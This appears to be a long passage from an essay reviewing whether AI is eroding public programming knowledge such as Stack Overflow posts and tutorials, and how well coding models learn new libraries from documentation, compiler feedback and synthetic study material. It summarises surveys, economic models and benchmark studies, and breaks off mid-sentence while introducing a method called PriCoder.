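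Programmers still solve problems, so much of what they would once have posted must now be somewhere else or only in their heads. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew responses from 169 countries, 83% of respondents said they search online when they need an answer, and 70% said they ask an AI. For specific answers, they turn to the people they work with (72%), the code itself (63%) and documentation (60%). Coding agents can also read the code and documentation, which supports the view that these are enough. But what colleagues explain to each other in person doesn't reach the web or a model.

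People still want to learn. Among the survey's respondents who are learning something, 52% are working on new coding skills and 79% on AI skills. These results describe an audience for tutorials but don't measure how many people write them.

AI companies' conversation logs may be the largest new store of programming knowledge. When a user and an agent work out why Gridlark 2 misreads dates, the log can contain the failed program, the error message, the attempted fixes and the run that succeeded. In one respect this is better than a forum post, because it can show whether the fix worked. But a log may also contain an employer's private code, which limits what the AI company can do with it.

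Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expect the company that attracts users first to gain an advantage from these private logs, because it can learn from its users' conversations while public data becomes scarce for its competitors. If they are right, the biggest AI companies have the least reason to worry that future models will run out of human problem-solving to learn from. A shortage of public data would matter more to small developers, researchers who train open models, and people who want to look up an answer without a chatbot.

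Some questions may have moved from Stack Overflow to other places online. KIberblick advises programmers to ask about open-source software in the project's own forum or its GitHub discussion pages, where the answer helps the next person or model. Bug reports on GitHub are useful in much the same way because they often pair an error with its cause. Other projects hold these discussions in chat groups on Discord or Slack, most of which search engines cannot read. The supply of training text would stay largely intact if questions moved to GitHub, but not if they moved to closed groups. The Stack Overflow studies described here can't distinguish between these shifts because they did not count posts in either place.

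Licensing mostly gives AI developers access to old knowledge. Stack Overflow signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, and its archive holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, though old answers become less accurate as the tools change. Users contributed this material under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse the text if they credit it and share adaptations on the same terms. PPC Land argues that this gives Stack Overflow less bargaining power than Reddit, whose data licences brought in $36 million in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), Stack Overflow's chief executive says that few people who share the chart of falling questions understand the company's business.

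AI developers can also pay programmers to write explanations and check answers. This could produce excellent lessons on a new tool, but the company that pays for them doesn't have to publish them. It also has to decide which tools are worth covering. Stack Overflow's volunteers made that choice without planning, by asking about whatever they were using.

### The incentive to write

Many people who wrote free technical material got something in return, such as a reputation, a better job or customers. AI can take that away even when it passes on what they wrote. For example, Adam Wathan, the creator of Tailwind CSS, a popular free tool for styling web pages, reported in January 2026 that traffic to Tailwind's documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and the company's revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever used the tool. Readers discovered the company's paid products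 through the documentation, and an AI assistant that answers from the same pages does not bring readers to the site.

This is a problem for the view that documentation can replace tutorials, because someone has to pay for the documentation. Independent tutorial writers who rely on advertising have a similar problem. PPC Land cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%.

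Economists disagree about whether volunteers will respond by writing less. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, argues that they probably won't. In Gans's model, contributors like to see questions answered, whoever answers them. Each is therefore tempted to leave the work to someone else. In slightly simplified notation, a contributor answers a question when

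B + u − k ≥ B · δp / (1 − (1 − p)δ),

where B is the contributor's satisfaction at seeing the question answered by anyone, *u* is the personal reward for writing the answer, and *k* is the effort it takes. The right-hand side is the value of waiting. It depends on *p*, the chance that the next contributor to see the question will answer it, and on δ, a number below 1 that discounts answers that come later.

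AI answers the easy questions, so the next person is less likely to be able to answer one that remains. Suppose B is 10 and δ is 0.9. If the next person's chance of being able to answer, *p*, falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the value of waiting falls from about 8.2 to 6.4, and the contributor becomes willing to put in about 1.8 units more effort. In this model, AI handles the simple questions and people answer harder ones than before, so the range of answered questions grows.

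Gans cautioned that this result might not hold if a site that depends on advertising loses too much traffic to survive, or if contributors resent giving free training data to commercial AI companies, which would lower *u*. So far, Stack Overflow's history fits these exceptions better than it fits the main prediction. Kim and colleagues found that the most committed answerers wrote less, and the number of hard questions has fallen even though their share has grown.

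AI companies could replace the lost reward with money, but Gans finds that payment works less well than one might expect. A higher fee makes every contributor more willing to answer, so one who mainly wants the question answered can more safely wait for someone else to answer it. A profit-seeking company would therefore leave some worthwhile answers unpaid for.

Sun (2026), in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*, adds a possibility that Gans's main model leaves out, which is that contributors can leave altogether. Sun describes a public archive of size K that changes in each period by

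h(K) − λK,

where h(K) is the new public knowledge that people add and λ is now the fraction of the archive that loses its value, for instance because a library has changed. Suppose an archive has 1,000 useful answers about Gridlark and a fifth of them go out of date every year. People must then write 200 new ones a year just to keep it level. Fast-changing tools need the most replacements, so their archives are the first to suffer when people stop writing.

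In Sun's model, AI reduces h(K) in two ways. People take questions to a chatbot instead of posting them, and contributors leave because AI has made their own work more rewarding than volunteering. Each contributor can handle one question at a time, so the chance that a question reaches someone is the number of contributors divided by the number of questions, up to a maximum of 1. With 40 contributors and 40 questions, every question gets attention. If AI diverts 10 questions but 25 contributors leave, 15 contributors remain for 30 questions, and only half the questions get attention. An archive that shrinks below a certain size may never recover, because too few people find it worth contributing to.

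Sun's model also suggests how to tell the two causes apart on a busy site. If questions fall but the share that gets answered holds steady or rises, private use of AI is the main cause. If both fall, contributors must be leaving in significant numbers. The remedy depends on the cause. Publishing solutions that people have reached with AI, much as Stack Overflow for Agents does for agents' notes, would replace some of the diverted questions but would not bring back the people who answered the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse leads to the stranger remedy of deliberately making AI advice less accurate so that people put in more effort themselves. Sun prefers public sharing because it preserves the AI's full ability.

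### From questions to tutorials

The detailed counts above all cover questions and answers, while the dispute about future models is largely about tutorials. Han and colleagues say they used Stack Overflow as a proxy because measuring all the technical knowledge on the web is not feasible. Stack Overflow also has to stand in for blogs, courses and technical books, and it is a rather weak proxy for them.

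A 99% fall in Stack Overflow questions doesn't imply a similar fall in tutorials, because people write them for different reasons. People post questions to get help, which a chatbot can give in seconds. Tutorial authors already know the answer, and may be writing to promote a product, teach a class or impress an employer. Chatbots don't remove those reasons, although they can shrink the audience. Bloggers also don't have to deal with Stack Overflow's moderators, whose strictness drove some people away before ChatGPT existed.

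Wikipedia is a somewhat closer comparison, since its articles explain a subject to readers who haven't asked a specific question. Kim and colleagues cite research in which views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT could write. If software writing followed the same pattern, beginners' guides to established tools would decline most, and writing about new tools would decline less. But Kim and colleagues also cite a study of Reddit in which newcomers posted more in communities about factual topics, where AI could help them write. AI makes tutorials easier to write, so the number of tutorials could rise while fewer of them draw on anyone's experience with the tool.

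Questions about new tools held up better than most for a time. Han and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's API, whose share of Stack Overflow questions rose from 0.008% before ChatGPT to 0.150% as programmers began to build on it. At September 2026's volume of questions, 0.150% would be one or two posts.

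## Can a model use a new tool by reading its documentation?

If a model can learn a new tool from its official documentation, a shrinking supply of human writing does much less harm. The study of Cangjie by Shen and colleagues is relevant because their agent could read Huawei's documentation and run Cangjie programs but had no forum posts, tutorials or other people's code.

### Learning Cangjie from the manual

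Shen and colleagues adapted three established sets of programming exercises. In 155 tasks the model had to write a Cangjie function from a description, in 165 it had to translate a Java program, and in 32 it had to repair a Cangjie program with one bug. A solution counted as correct only if it passed tests hidden from the model.

The agent had up to 15 turns for each task, and in each turn it chose one of these actions:

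- list the contents of the documentation;
- open a particular section;
- search the documentation by meaning;
- look up a type (a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text);
- run any piece of code and see the output or the error;
- submit a complete solution, which the system ran against a set of public tests.

The loop ended when a solution passed the public tests or the turns ran out.

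In one successful run, the model Qwen3-Max took twelve turns to complete a task that involved splitting a piece of text and converting the parts to whole numbers.

1. In turns 1 and 2, the agent searched for how to split text and how to convert it to a number in Cangjie.
2. In turn 3 it tried to open a page at the wrong address and got nothing back. It then browsed the list of contents and found the page on conversion.
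3. In turn 6 it ran a short program that did only the conversion.
4. In turn 7 it tried the whole function, which failed because the code mishandled Cangjie's Option type, a wrapper for values that may be missing.
5. After another search and a type lookup, it tried again in turn 10. This time the error was an "undeclared identifier", because the program had not imported the library it needed.
6. In turn 11 the agent looked up the library's location, and in turn 12 it submitted a solution that passed.

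The manual contained every fact the agent needed, but the agent identified them only by making mistakes. A tutorial on reading numbers from text might have combined the conversion, the Option type and the import in one ten-line example.

Shen and colleagues compared the full agent with three simpler setups. With no help, the model answered directly. With one retrieval, it wrote up to five search queries, received the matching passages and then answered. With repeated retrieval, it could search in up to five rounds. It could not run code in any of the three. The table shows the share of the 155 code-writing tasks that each model solved.

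| Model | No help | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval | Full agent |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.23% | 40.00% | 47.10% | 63.23% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.74% | 46.45% | 52.90% | 73.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.16% | 59.35% | 65.81% | 81.94% |

Two models that knew almost no Cangjie solved about half of the tasks after only reading the documentation. Before reading it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already did much better than those two had. It may have seen some Cangjie in training, since the language had been public for more than a year when Anthropic released the model, or it may have guessed well from similar languages.

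When Qwen3-Max could not run code, its score fell from 73.55% to 53.55%, a loss of 31 tasks that left it almost level with repeated retrieval. It fell to the same score when it could run code but could not search by meaning. It scored 57.42% without the type lookup and 65.81% without the list of contents. So the agent needed both good access to the manual and a way to test what it had understood.

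The comparison slightly favours the full agent, which could see the results of the public tests while the retrieval versions could not. Some of its gain may therefore come from learning what the tests required, but probably not most of it. The share of Qwen3-Max's programs that compiled also rose, from 57% with repeated retrieval to 81% with the full agent, and compiling depends on knowing the language rather than the tests.

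Most of the remaining failures were also about the language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 28 tasks as a full agent, and 21 of those programs did not compile. DeepSeek-V3.2 could write almost no correct Cangjie without help, yet it repaired 56% of the faulty programs. Repair may have been easier than writing from scratch partly because each task came with a nearly complete program, which left the model much less to work out.

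Shen and colleagues also report that their agents beat models with extra training on Cangjie. One such model solved 34.84% of the code-writing tasks, and another solved 61.21% of the translation tasks, compared with 64% to 76% for the agents. But the trained models had about 7 billion weights each, far fewer than the models behind the agents. Researchers would need to try both methods with the same model to find out whether reading the manual works better than training on it.

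The tasks were also short and self-contained, and Cangjie has well-organised documentation from a very large company. Shen and colleagues say their results depend on the quality of that documentation, and they leave whole projects and other languages for later work.

### Getting the agent to open the manual

An agent that has to write Cangjie will almost certainly recognize that it needs the manual, but it may not recognize this when it uses a new version of a familiar tool. Vercel ran into this problem when it tested coding agents on functions introduced in Next.js 16.

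| What the agent had | Tests passed |
| :--- | ---: |
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation in an optional skill | 53% |
| The same skill, with instructions to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation, always in the context | 100% |

The skill contained the right documentation, but in 56% of cases the agent never opened it. The agent had to decide whether a task required the skill, and current models often fail to use the tools they have. An agent that is confident about Next.js has little reason to look anything up.

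An explicit instruction raised the rate of use above 95%, though the wording mattered more than Vercel had expected. Agents told to open the skill first followed the documentation closely and overlooked parts of the project. In one test, they wrote the web page correctly but missed a necessary change to the configuration file. They got both right when told to explore the project first and then open the skill.

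The index was a compressed list in AGENTS.md of where to find each topic, with an instruction to rely on the documentation more than on training. At 8 kilobytes it took up little of the context, and the agent opened the full pages only when it needed them. Vercel suggests three reasons for its success: the agent no longer had to choose whether to look, the index was there on every turn, and the agent did not have to decide whether to read the documentation before or after exploring the project. The company calls this a working theory, and its test can't separate the three reasons.

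The perfect score deserves some caution because Vercel makes Next.js and does not name the model or say how many tests it ran. Its published pass rates fit a set of 19 tests, which would mean the index passed four more than the instructed skill. Vercel also shortened the index while checking it against the same tests, so the score may slightly overstate how well the index works. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a rise from about 10 tests passed to all 19.

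The Next.js team has since built this method into the framework. Since version 16.2, the framework has included its own documentation, so agents read pages that match the installed version. In version 16.3, if the command that starts the development server detects a coding agent, it adds a notice to AGENTS.md that begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and points to the bundled pages. The team has withdrawn its older skills that only held reference material, but it keeps skills for jobs with many steps, such as moving a project to a new caching system one feature at a time.

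A small project could copy much of this with little work. Gridlark's makers could put their existing manual inside the package and add a short index.

### When a model has the page and still writes the old code

A model may also read the right page and not follow it. Its output depends on both its weights and its context, and these can conflict. If the context contains Gridlark 2's page on `open_sheet`, but the training data contained thousands of programs that used `load_sheet`, the model may still write the old name. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict.

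Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, measured how often models rely on outdated knowledge even when told about a change. They collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries for data science and machine learning, all from versions released after December 2023. Of these changes, 45 retired a function in favour of another, 128 altered a function and 97 added one. The researchers asked 11 models with earlier knowledge cutoffs to write a short program using each function. In one condition the model received a brief note describing the change, and in the other it also received the function's full documentation.

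With only the note, 74.64% of the programs contained some attempt to use the updated function, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, 92.87% contained an attempt, and 66.36% of those ran. The share of all programs that both attempted to use the updated function and ran was therefore roughly 32% with the note and 62% with the documentation. Even these rates may overstate success, because the researchers checked only that a program ran, not that its result was right.

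Altered functions caused the most trouble. With full documentation, 58% of the programs that used them ran, compared with about 64% for new functions and 77% for replacements for retired ones. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function creates a stronger conflict than an unfamiliar name. If Gridlark's makers had kept the name `load_sheet` and only changed the order of its inputs, the name would have prompted the model to use the old order.

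Models can make the same mistake with a new function because it resembles one they remember, although defenders of documentation count on such resemblances to help models use new tools. In one case GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the study, had the documentation for `unique_values`, a function that the library NumPy added in June 2024. The model still used NumPy's older function `unique`, even though the researchers had told it to reason about the documentation and then check its program.

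More documentation did not always help. For altered functions, 78% of GPT-4o mini's programs ran when it had the note, but only 70% ran when it had the full documentation. For CodeLlama-13B, an older open model, the share fell from 42% to 14%. Asking models to reason first and then compare their program with the documentation raised the overall share that ran from 66% to about 74%. About four fifths of that improvement came from the comparison.

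The models in this study were weak by current standards. The largest open one had 34 billion weights. Even after the self-check, ordinary mistakes such as faulty syntax caused about 48% of the crashes in programs that used the updated function. The models also had to answer without running their programs, whereas an agent would have seen most of these failures and tried again.

Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, tested newer models with and without a chance to correct their errors. Each task asked for a small program in the language Rust that depended on a recently changed library function. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests in 43.3% of attempts without feedback, and in 85.0% when it could read the compiler's errors and revise its program for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 35.0% to 75.0%, and the smallest of the seven models, with 9 billion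 weights, rose from 10.0% to 48.3%.

The researchers also built a system that reports errors sooner by repeatedly completing the unfinished program with placeholders and compiling it while the model is still writing. It typically reported an error 3 lines after the faulty code, compared with 89 lines when the compiler had to wait for the whole file. With this system, every program from Claude Opus 4.8 passed Rust's strict compiler, but 13.3% still failed the tests.

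A strong model with a strict compiler can therefore correct most of the mistakes caused by its outdated knowledge. The mistakes most likely to remain are those that raise no error, such as when a function keeps its name but starts skipping hidden rows.

### Which parts of the text do the work

Documentation contains several kinds of text, some of which also appear in tutorials. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, removed one kind at a time to see which the models relied on. They used 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. Each function's page had a description, a list of parameters (the inputs the function accepts) and some example code. They gave the model the beginning of a short program and its intended output, and asked it to supply the missing line.

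A coding model with 32 billion weights, given five retrieved pages of documentation, solved 66% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the library. Without the example code in those pages, it solved 22% to 39%. Deleting the descriptions made little difference, and deleting the parameter lists helped slightly.

Scores fell partly because the search had trouble finding the right page without an example to match. But when the researchers gave the model the correct page, deleting the example still lowered its scores, from 79–90% to 56–84%.

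However, the researchers had made each task from the example on the function's own page, so a model given that example could often copy the answer. They also tested models on 133 functions from Ivy, a machine-learning library, using pages whose examples differed from the tasks.

| Model | No page | Full page | Page without example | Example only |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
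| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 79.0% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

Four of the five models did better without the example. It hurt the weaker models most, because they copied details that did not fit the task. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers and could adapt the example to a new purpose.

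In one such failure, described by Chen and colleagues, a task needed a function with the setting "SAME", but the only example on the page used "VALID", and the 32-billion-weight Qwen model copied "VALID". When the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, the model answered correctly. It also stopped passing one of the inputs incorrectly, a mistake the description had already warned against.

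This is some of the best evidence for what a tutorial could add. Most of the reference pages in the study had only one example. A tutorial usually shows a function being used for a particular purpose, so several tutorials together show several uses. A model that sees these different uses can tell which details are essential and which belong to one case. The tool's makers could provide the same variety by adding examples to the manual, so the benefit depends on the examples and not on who wrote them.

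A direct comparison of tutorials with documentation dates from 2024. Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CODERAG-BENCH*, built a collection of about 79,000 tutorial pages, 34,000 pages of Python documentation, 23.5 million Stack Overflow posts and 1.7 million files from GitHub. They let models retrieve from one source at a time. On tasks that called for a wide range of Python libraries, GPT-4o solved 44.6% with no retrieval and the following shares with each source:

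- documentation, 47.6%;
- tutorials, 44.2%;
- Stack Overflow posts, 40.3%;
- GitHub files, 39.4%.

None of these sources helped on tasks inside an existing project. GPT-4o solved 32.4% of the tasks without retrieval, 27.8% to 29.0% with these sources, and 62.2% when it could retrieve the project's own code. This fits Willison's experience that agents learned private libraries by reading code that already used them.

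These figures are weak evidence about new tools. Most of the tasks used common libraries that GPT-4o already knew, so extra text was often a distraction. The test also put tutorials at a disadvantage, because models saw only the first 500 tokens of each document and the average tutorial page was about 1,500 tokens long. In many cases the model would have seen the introduction but not the part that solved its problem.

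Wang and colleagues separated out the tasks that used the 20 least common libraries. On these tasks, giving GPT-4o the correct page of documentation raised its score from 20.7% to 27.6%. The percentages fit a set of 29 tasks, so the gain was probably two tasks. The researchers did not report how tutorials affected scores on this group, which was the closest to using a new tool.

### Languages that resemble nothing else

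A programmer who knows Java or Swift will recognise much of Cangjie. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) studied how agents cope when a language offers almost nothing familiar. They used four esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. A Brainfuck program, for example, is written with eight symbols that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play.

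The agents attempted 80 simple exercises in each language, such as sorting a list of numbers. They could run their code as often as they liked and had three chances to submit each answer. Six agents that scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified varied much more widely on these exercises. Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3% on average, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7%.

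The best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, though nothing in their instructions had suggested this. On one exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse working parts, so it did not have to keep track of every position. When the researchers banned generators, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck exercises instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

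Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach it to weaker agents. Some received written advice to build a generator out of reusable parts and test it locally. Others also received a small library of working helper code, with notes but no solutions to the exercises. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck exercises each agent solved.

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
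| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

An explanation of the method alone barely helped. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently understood the method but could not write the code for it, and Haiku could not use the code even when it was provided. GPT-5.4 mini had similar results in Befunge-98, another of the four languages, where it solved 11 exercises with no help, 15 with advice and 64 with the code.

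A good tutorial provides both kinds of help: it explains an approach and gives working code. If these results carry over to ordinary tools, agents need the code most. The helper library came mostly from records of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts, so in this case a stronger model supplied the help. This doesn't show whether models can do the same for a tool they have never seen.

Esoteric languages are an imperfect stand-in for new technology because they are old and publicly documented, so the agents had probably seen them in training. Sharma and colleagues claim only that such languages are rare compared with mainstream ones. Also, few developers would design a new tool as awkward as Brainfuck. The study is more informative about companies' private languages and odd configuration formats, where an agent also has little prior knowledge to use.

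### What documentation leaves out

Most of these studies used tools with good documentation. Ashik and colleagues discarded any change whose documentation was missing, incomplete or ambiguous. Chen and colleagues picked libraries with clearly separated descriptions, parameter lists and examples, and used only functions that had an example. These choices make sense for testing whether a model can use a manual, but they exclude many of the cases in which a tutorial or a forum post would help most.

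Undocumented bugs are one such case. If Gridlark 2 misreads certain dates and its makers don't know, its manual will be wrong about dates. An agent that trusts the manual will look for the fault in its own program. It might find the real cause by experimenting or by reading Gridlark's source code, but the exercises in Cangjie and Rust weren't designed to test this, only whether a model could learn how a language or library is supposed to behave.

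Clashes between tools are even less likely to appear in a manual, because no single maker is responsible for them. Tests tend to exclude them as well, though they are often the problem on a programmer's own computer. Ashik and colleagues, for example, ran each program in a separate environment with only the library in question and its dependencies, so that other packages could not interfere.

Advice on design is different because a tool's makers can write it. In Next.js 16.3, a page that has to wait for data can trigger an error message with three fixes. The programmer can show a placeholder while the data loads, store the data for reuse, or make the visitor wait. Each fix links to a documentation page that explains its trade-offs and the mistakes an agent is likely to make. The Next.js team calls these choices product decisions because the right one depends on what the web page is for. The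 team has written more than ten of these documentation pages.

People usually look for this kind of judgement in a tutorial. A tool's makers can offer such advice only on choices they know are difficult, and they often learn which ones are difficult from users who got them wrong, which a brand-new tool doesn't have. The tests described above would not detect that this advice is missing, because they only check whether short programs run or give the right output. For example, a program that loads a whole year's sales files to read one number from each would pass.

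Researchers could measure what is lost without human explanations by testing agents on faults that users reported after a tool's release and that its manual still does not mention. One group of agents would get the manual, the source code and a way to run programs, and a second group would also get the users' posts. To test design choices, researchers would need projects large enough that a poor early choice causes trouble later. Wang and colleagues came closest to this comparison by testing each kind of source separately, but they used a 2024 model that could not run its code, and they tested it mostly on libraries it had already learned.

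## How new facts enter the weights, and whether models can write the lessons

If a model's weights already contained `open_sheet`, agents wouldn't have to look it up in every session, but getting it there usually takes more than adding the right page to the training data. The strongest technical argument for human tutorials is that many people explaining the same tool produce the repetition and variety that training seems to need.

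### Why one official page may not be enough

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the count was about 10 and more than 55% when it was about 10,000.

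To test whether rare facts are simply harder, the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first run, which suggests that the documents had made the difference. The counts of relevant documents are too high, since only a third of those the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

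The same pattern holds for code. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) counted how often functions from cloud services appeared in a large collection of public code. Models called the common functions well, but a much smaller share of their calls to the rare ones were valid.

Frequency is only part of the explanation, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model on the biographies and then on questions and answers about half the people, and tested it with questions about the other half.

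| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers |
| :--- | ---: |
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| One per person, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but not answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal state and found that it had tied a person's employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name. It could predict the employer after reading the rest of the biography, but not from the name alone. When the order of the sentences varied, only the name reliably came before the employer, so the model learned to connect the two.

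Gridlark's manual could cause the same problem. If `open_sheet` appears only under the heading "Reading files", after the same introductory sentence, a model may learn to complete that page without learning to write `open_sheet` when a user wants to add up a column of sales. Tutorials would put `open_sheet` after many different requests.

Two of Allen-Zhu and Li's other results suggest that a new tool may need fewer explanations than the table implies. Training on several varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one. And when the researchers mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the main training data, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Current models have been trained on good explanations of thousands of libraries, which may help them learn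 a thinly documented one.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which studied much larger models, also gives some reason for optimism. It tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the leading ones have stored nearly all of them, and that most remaining errors are failures of recall. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts it had stored but could not produce directly. But most facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere on the web, whereas a function released last month might appear on only one page.

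Varied wording still matters when developers add facts to a finished model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught small models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. Some models saw the same statement repeated in two formats. Others saw 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions and everyday consequences. The researchers graded each answer strictly, for whether it was right, and leniently, for whether it at least contained the fact. After repetition, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models often stated the fact but failed to apply it. After varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

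### Making many texts out of one

These results explain why many texts about a tool help, but they don't show that people have to write them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, a program produced most of the variety from templates.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried the idea on real documents with a method called EntiGraph. Their source was a set of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. EntiGraph has two steps:

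1. A model, in this case GPT-4, reads a document and lists the important things in it, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For every pair and every group of three on the list, the model writes a new text about how they relate to one another in that document.

The second step forces variety because each text has a different subject. A model that listed Gridlark's sixty functions could write about 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. One text might explain how `open_sheet` affects the function that removes duplicates, but many other combinations would give the model nothing useful to explain.

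EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original documents without giving it access to them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Continued pretraining on the original documents alone slightly lowered its accuracy, and plain paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph as the amount of text grew.

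GPT-4 may already have been trained on some of these documents and passed on information from them. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, below the much smaller model's score after training.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, by Meta researchers Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), describes a method that lets a model choose how to study a document. The model reads the document and proposes ways to learn it, such as a timeline for a history article or practice problems for a theorem. It then carries out each suggestion separately, and the results become training text. In one version, the researchers also told the model what kind of test to expect.

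Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 4 billion words of study material from a set of Wikipedia articles and then trained on that material. The articles made up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, so the model wrote roughly 650,000 words per article. It was tested on 3,449 obscure factual questions that the articles answered.

| Training text | Correct answers |
| :--- | ---: |
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
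| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers written by the model | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, with the type of test known | 66.3% |

The same model scored 65.9% when it had the right article in its context, so Active Reading matched looking up the answer. Lin and colleagues found that Active Reading's texts covered no more of the answers than the other methods' texts did, but were more varied, and they credit that variety for the result. The small model learned no better from material written by a model with 70 billion weights than from material it wrote itself.

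Active Reading did less well on company financial reports, where many questions require calculation or reasoning. Scores rose from 6.0% to 26.8%, but the model reached 44.4% with the report in its context. Gains were also smaller when there was more to learn. After training on a trillion tokens derived from all of Wikipedia, a similar model rose from 7.3% to 23.5% on a broader set of the obscure questions. These models had almost certainly already seen Wikipedia during pretraining, so the test is better evidence that study material can strengthen weak memories than that a model can learn something entirely new.

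### Paraphrases or explanations

Neither method produced text quite like a blog post or a forum thread about a new tool. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested those forms directly. They chose 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after their model's training data ended, and had a model rewrite each one as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers in the style of Stack Exchange, the family of sites that includes Stack Overflow.

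In the version closest to real pretraining, the researchers resumed training a model with 7 billion weights, using its original settings. Every condition contained the same number of tokens about the documents. The scores are for multiple-choice questions, some about facts in the documents and others that required combining those facts.

| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
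| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and the three rewritten forms | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Only the three rewritten forms | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model learned more from the rewritten forms than from repetition or paraphrase, even about facts that the original stated word for word. The gains were modest in absolute terms, but the training was short. However, when the model had to complete sentences in specific words, it did worse after training on only the rewritten forms than when the original was included. Programming requires exact names such as `open_sheet`, so a developer would probably want to keep the manual in the training data.

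The three forms worked about equally well, and the model that wrote them did not have to be strong. Lee and colleagues tried eleven combinations of writing model and settings, and all of them beat paraphrasing. The model that had the least knowledge of the subjects produced the best teaching material. The researchers suggest that the writing model only has to restate the source, though they caution that this may not hold in a very specialised field where the model has trouble interpreting it. A library with a very unusual design could be such a case.

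The researchers repeated the test with explanations that people had published on the web and again found a benefit that grew with model size. That test covered only two documents, too few to tell whether people's explanations teach better or worse than a model's.

### Machine-written lessons about new libraries

A model needs to be able to write programs with a library as well as answer questions about it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested whether models could train themselves to write programs with two Python libraries: ndonnx, which has 179 functions, and numba-cuda, which has 725. Both libraries first appeared in June 2024, but the researchers used versions from December 2025 and February 2026, which the models had probably not seen.

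The researchers first gave DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, the complete documentation for the ndonnx library and asked it to write 200 exercises with solutions. When run, 46% of the solutions had an obvious error, often a call to a function that doesn't exist. Of the exercises, 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions, so they were much simpler than real work.

Their own method, PriCoder, builds up the exercises gradually:

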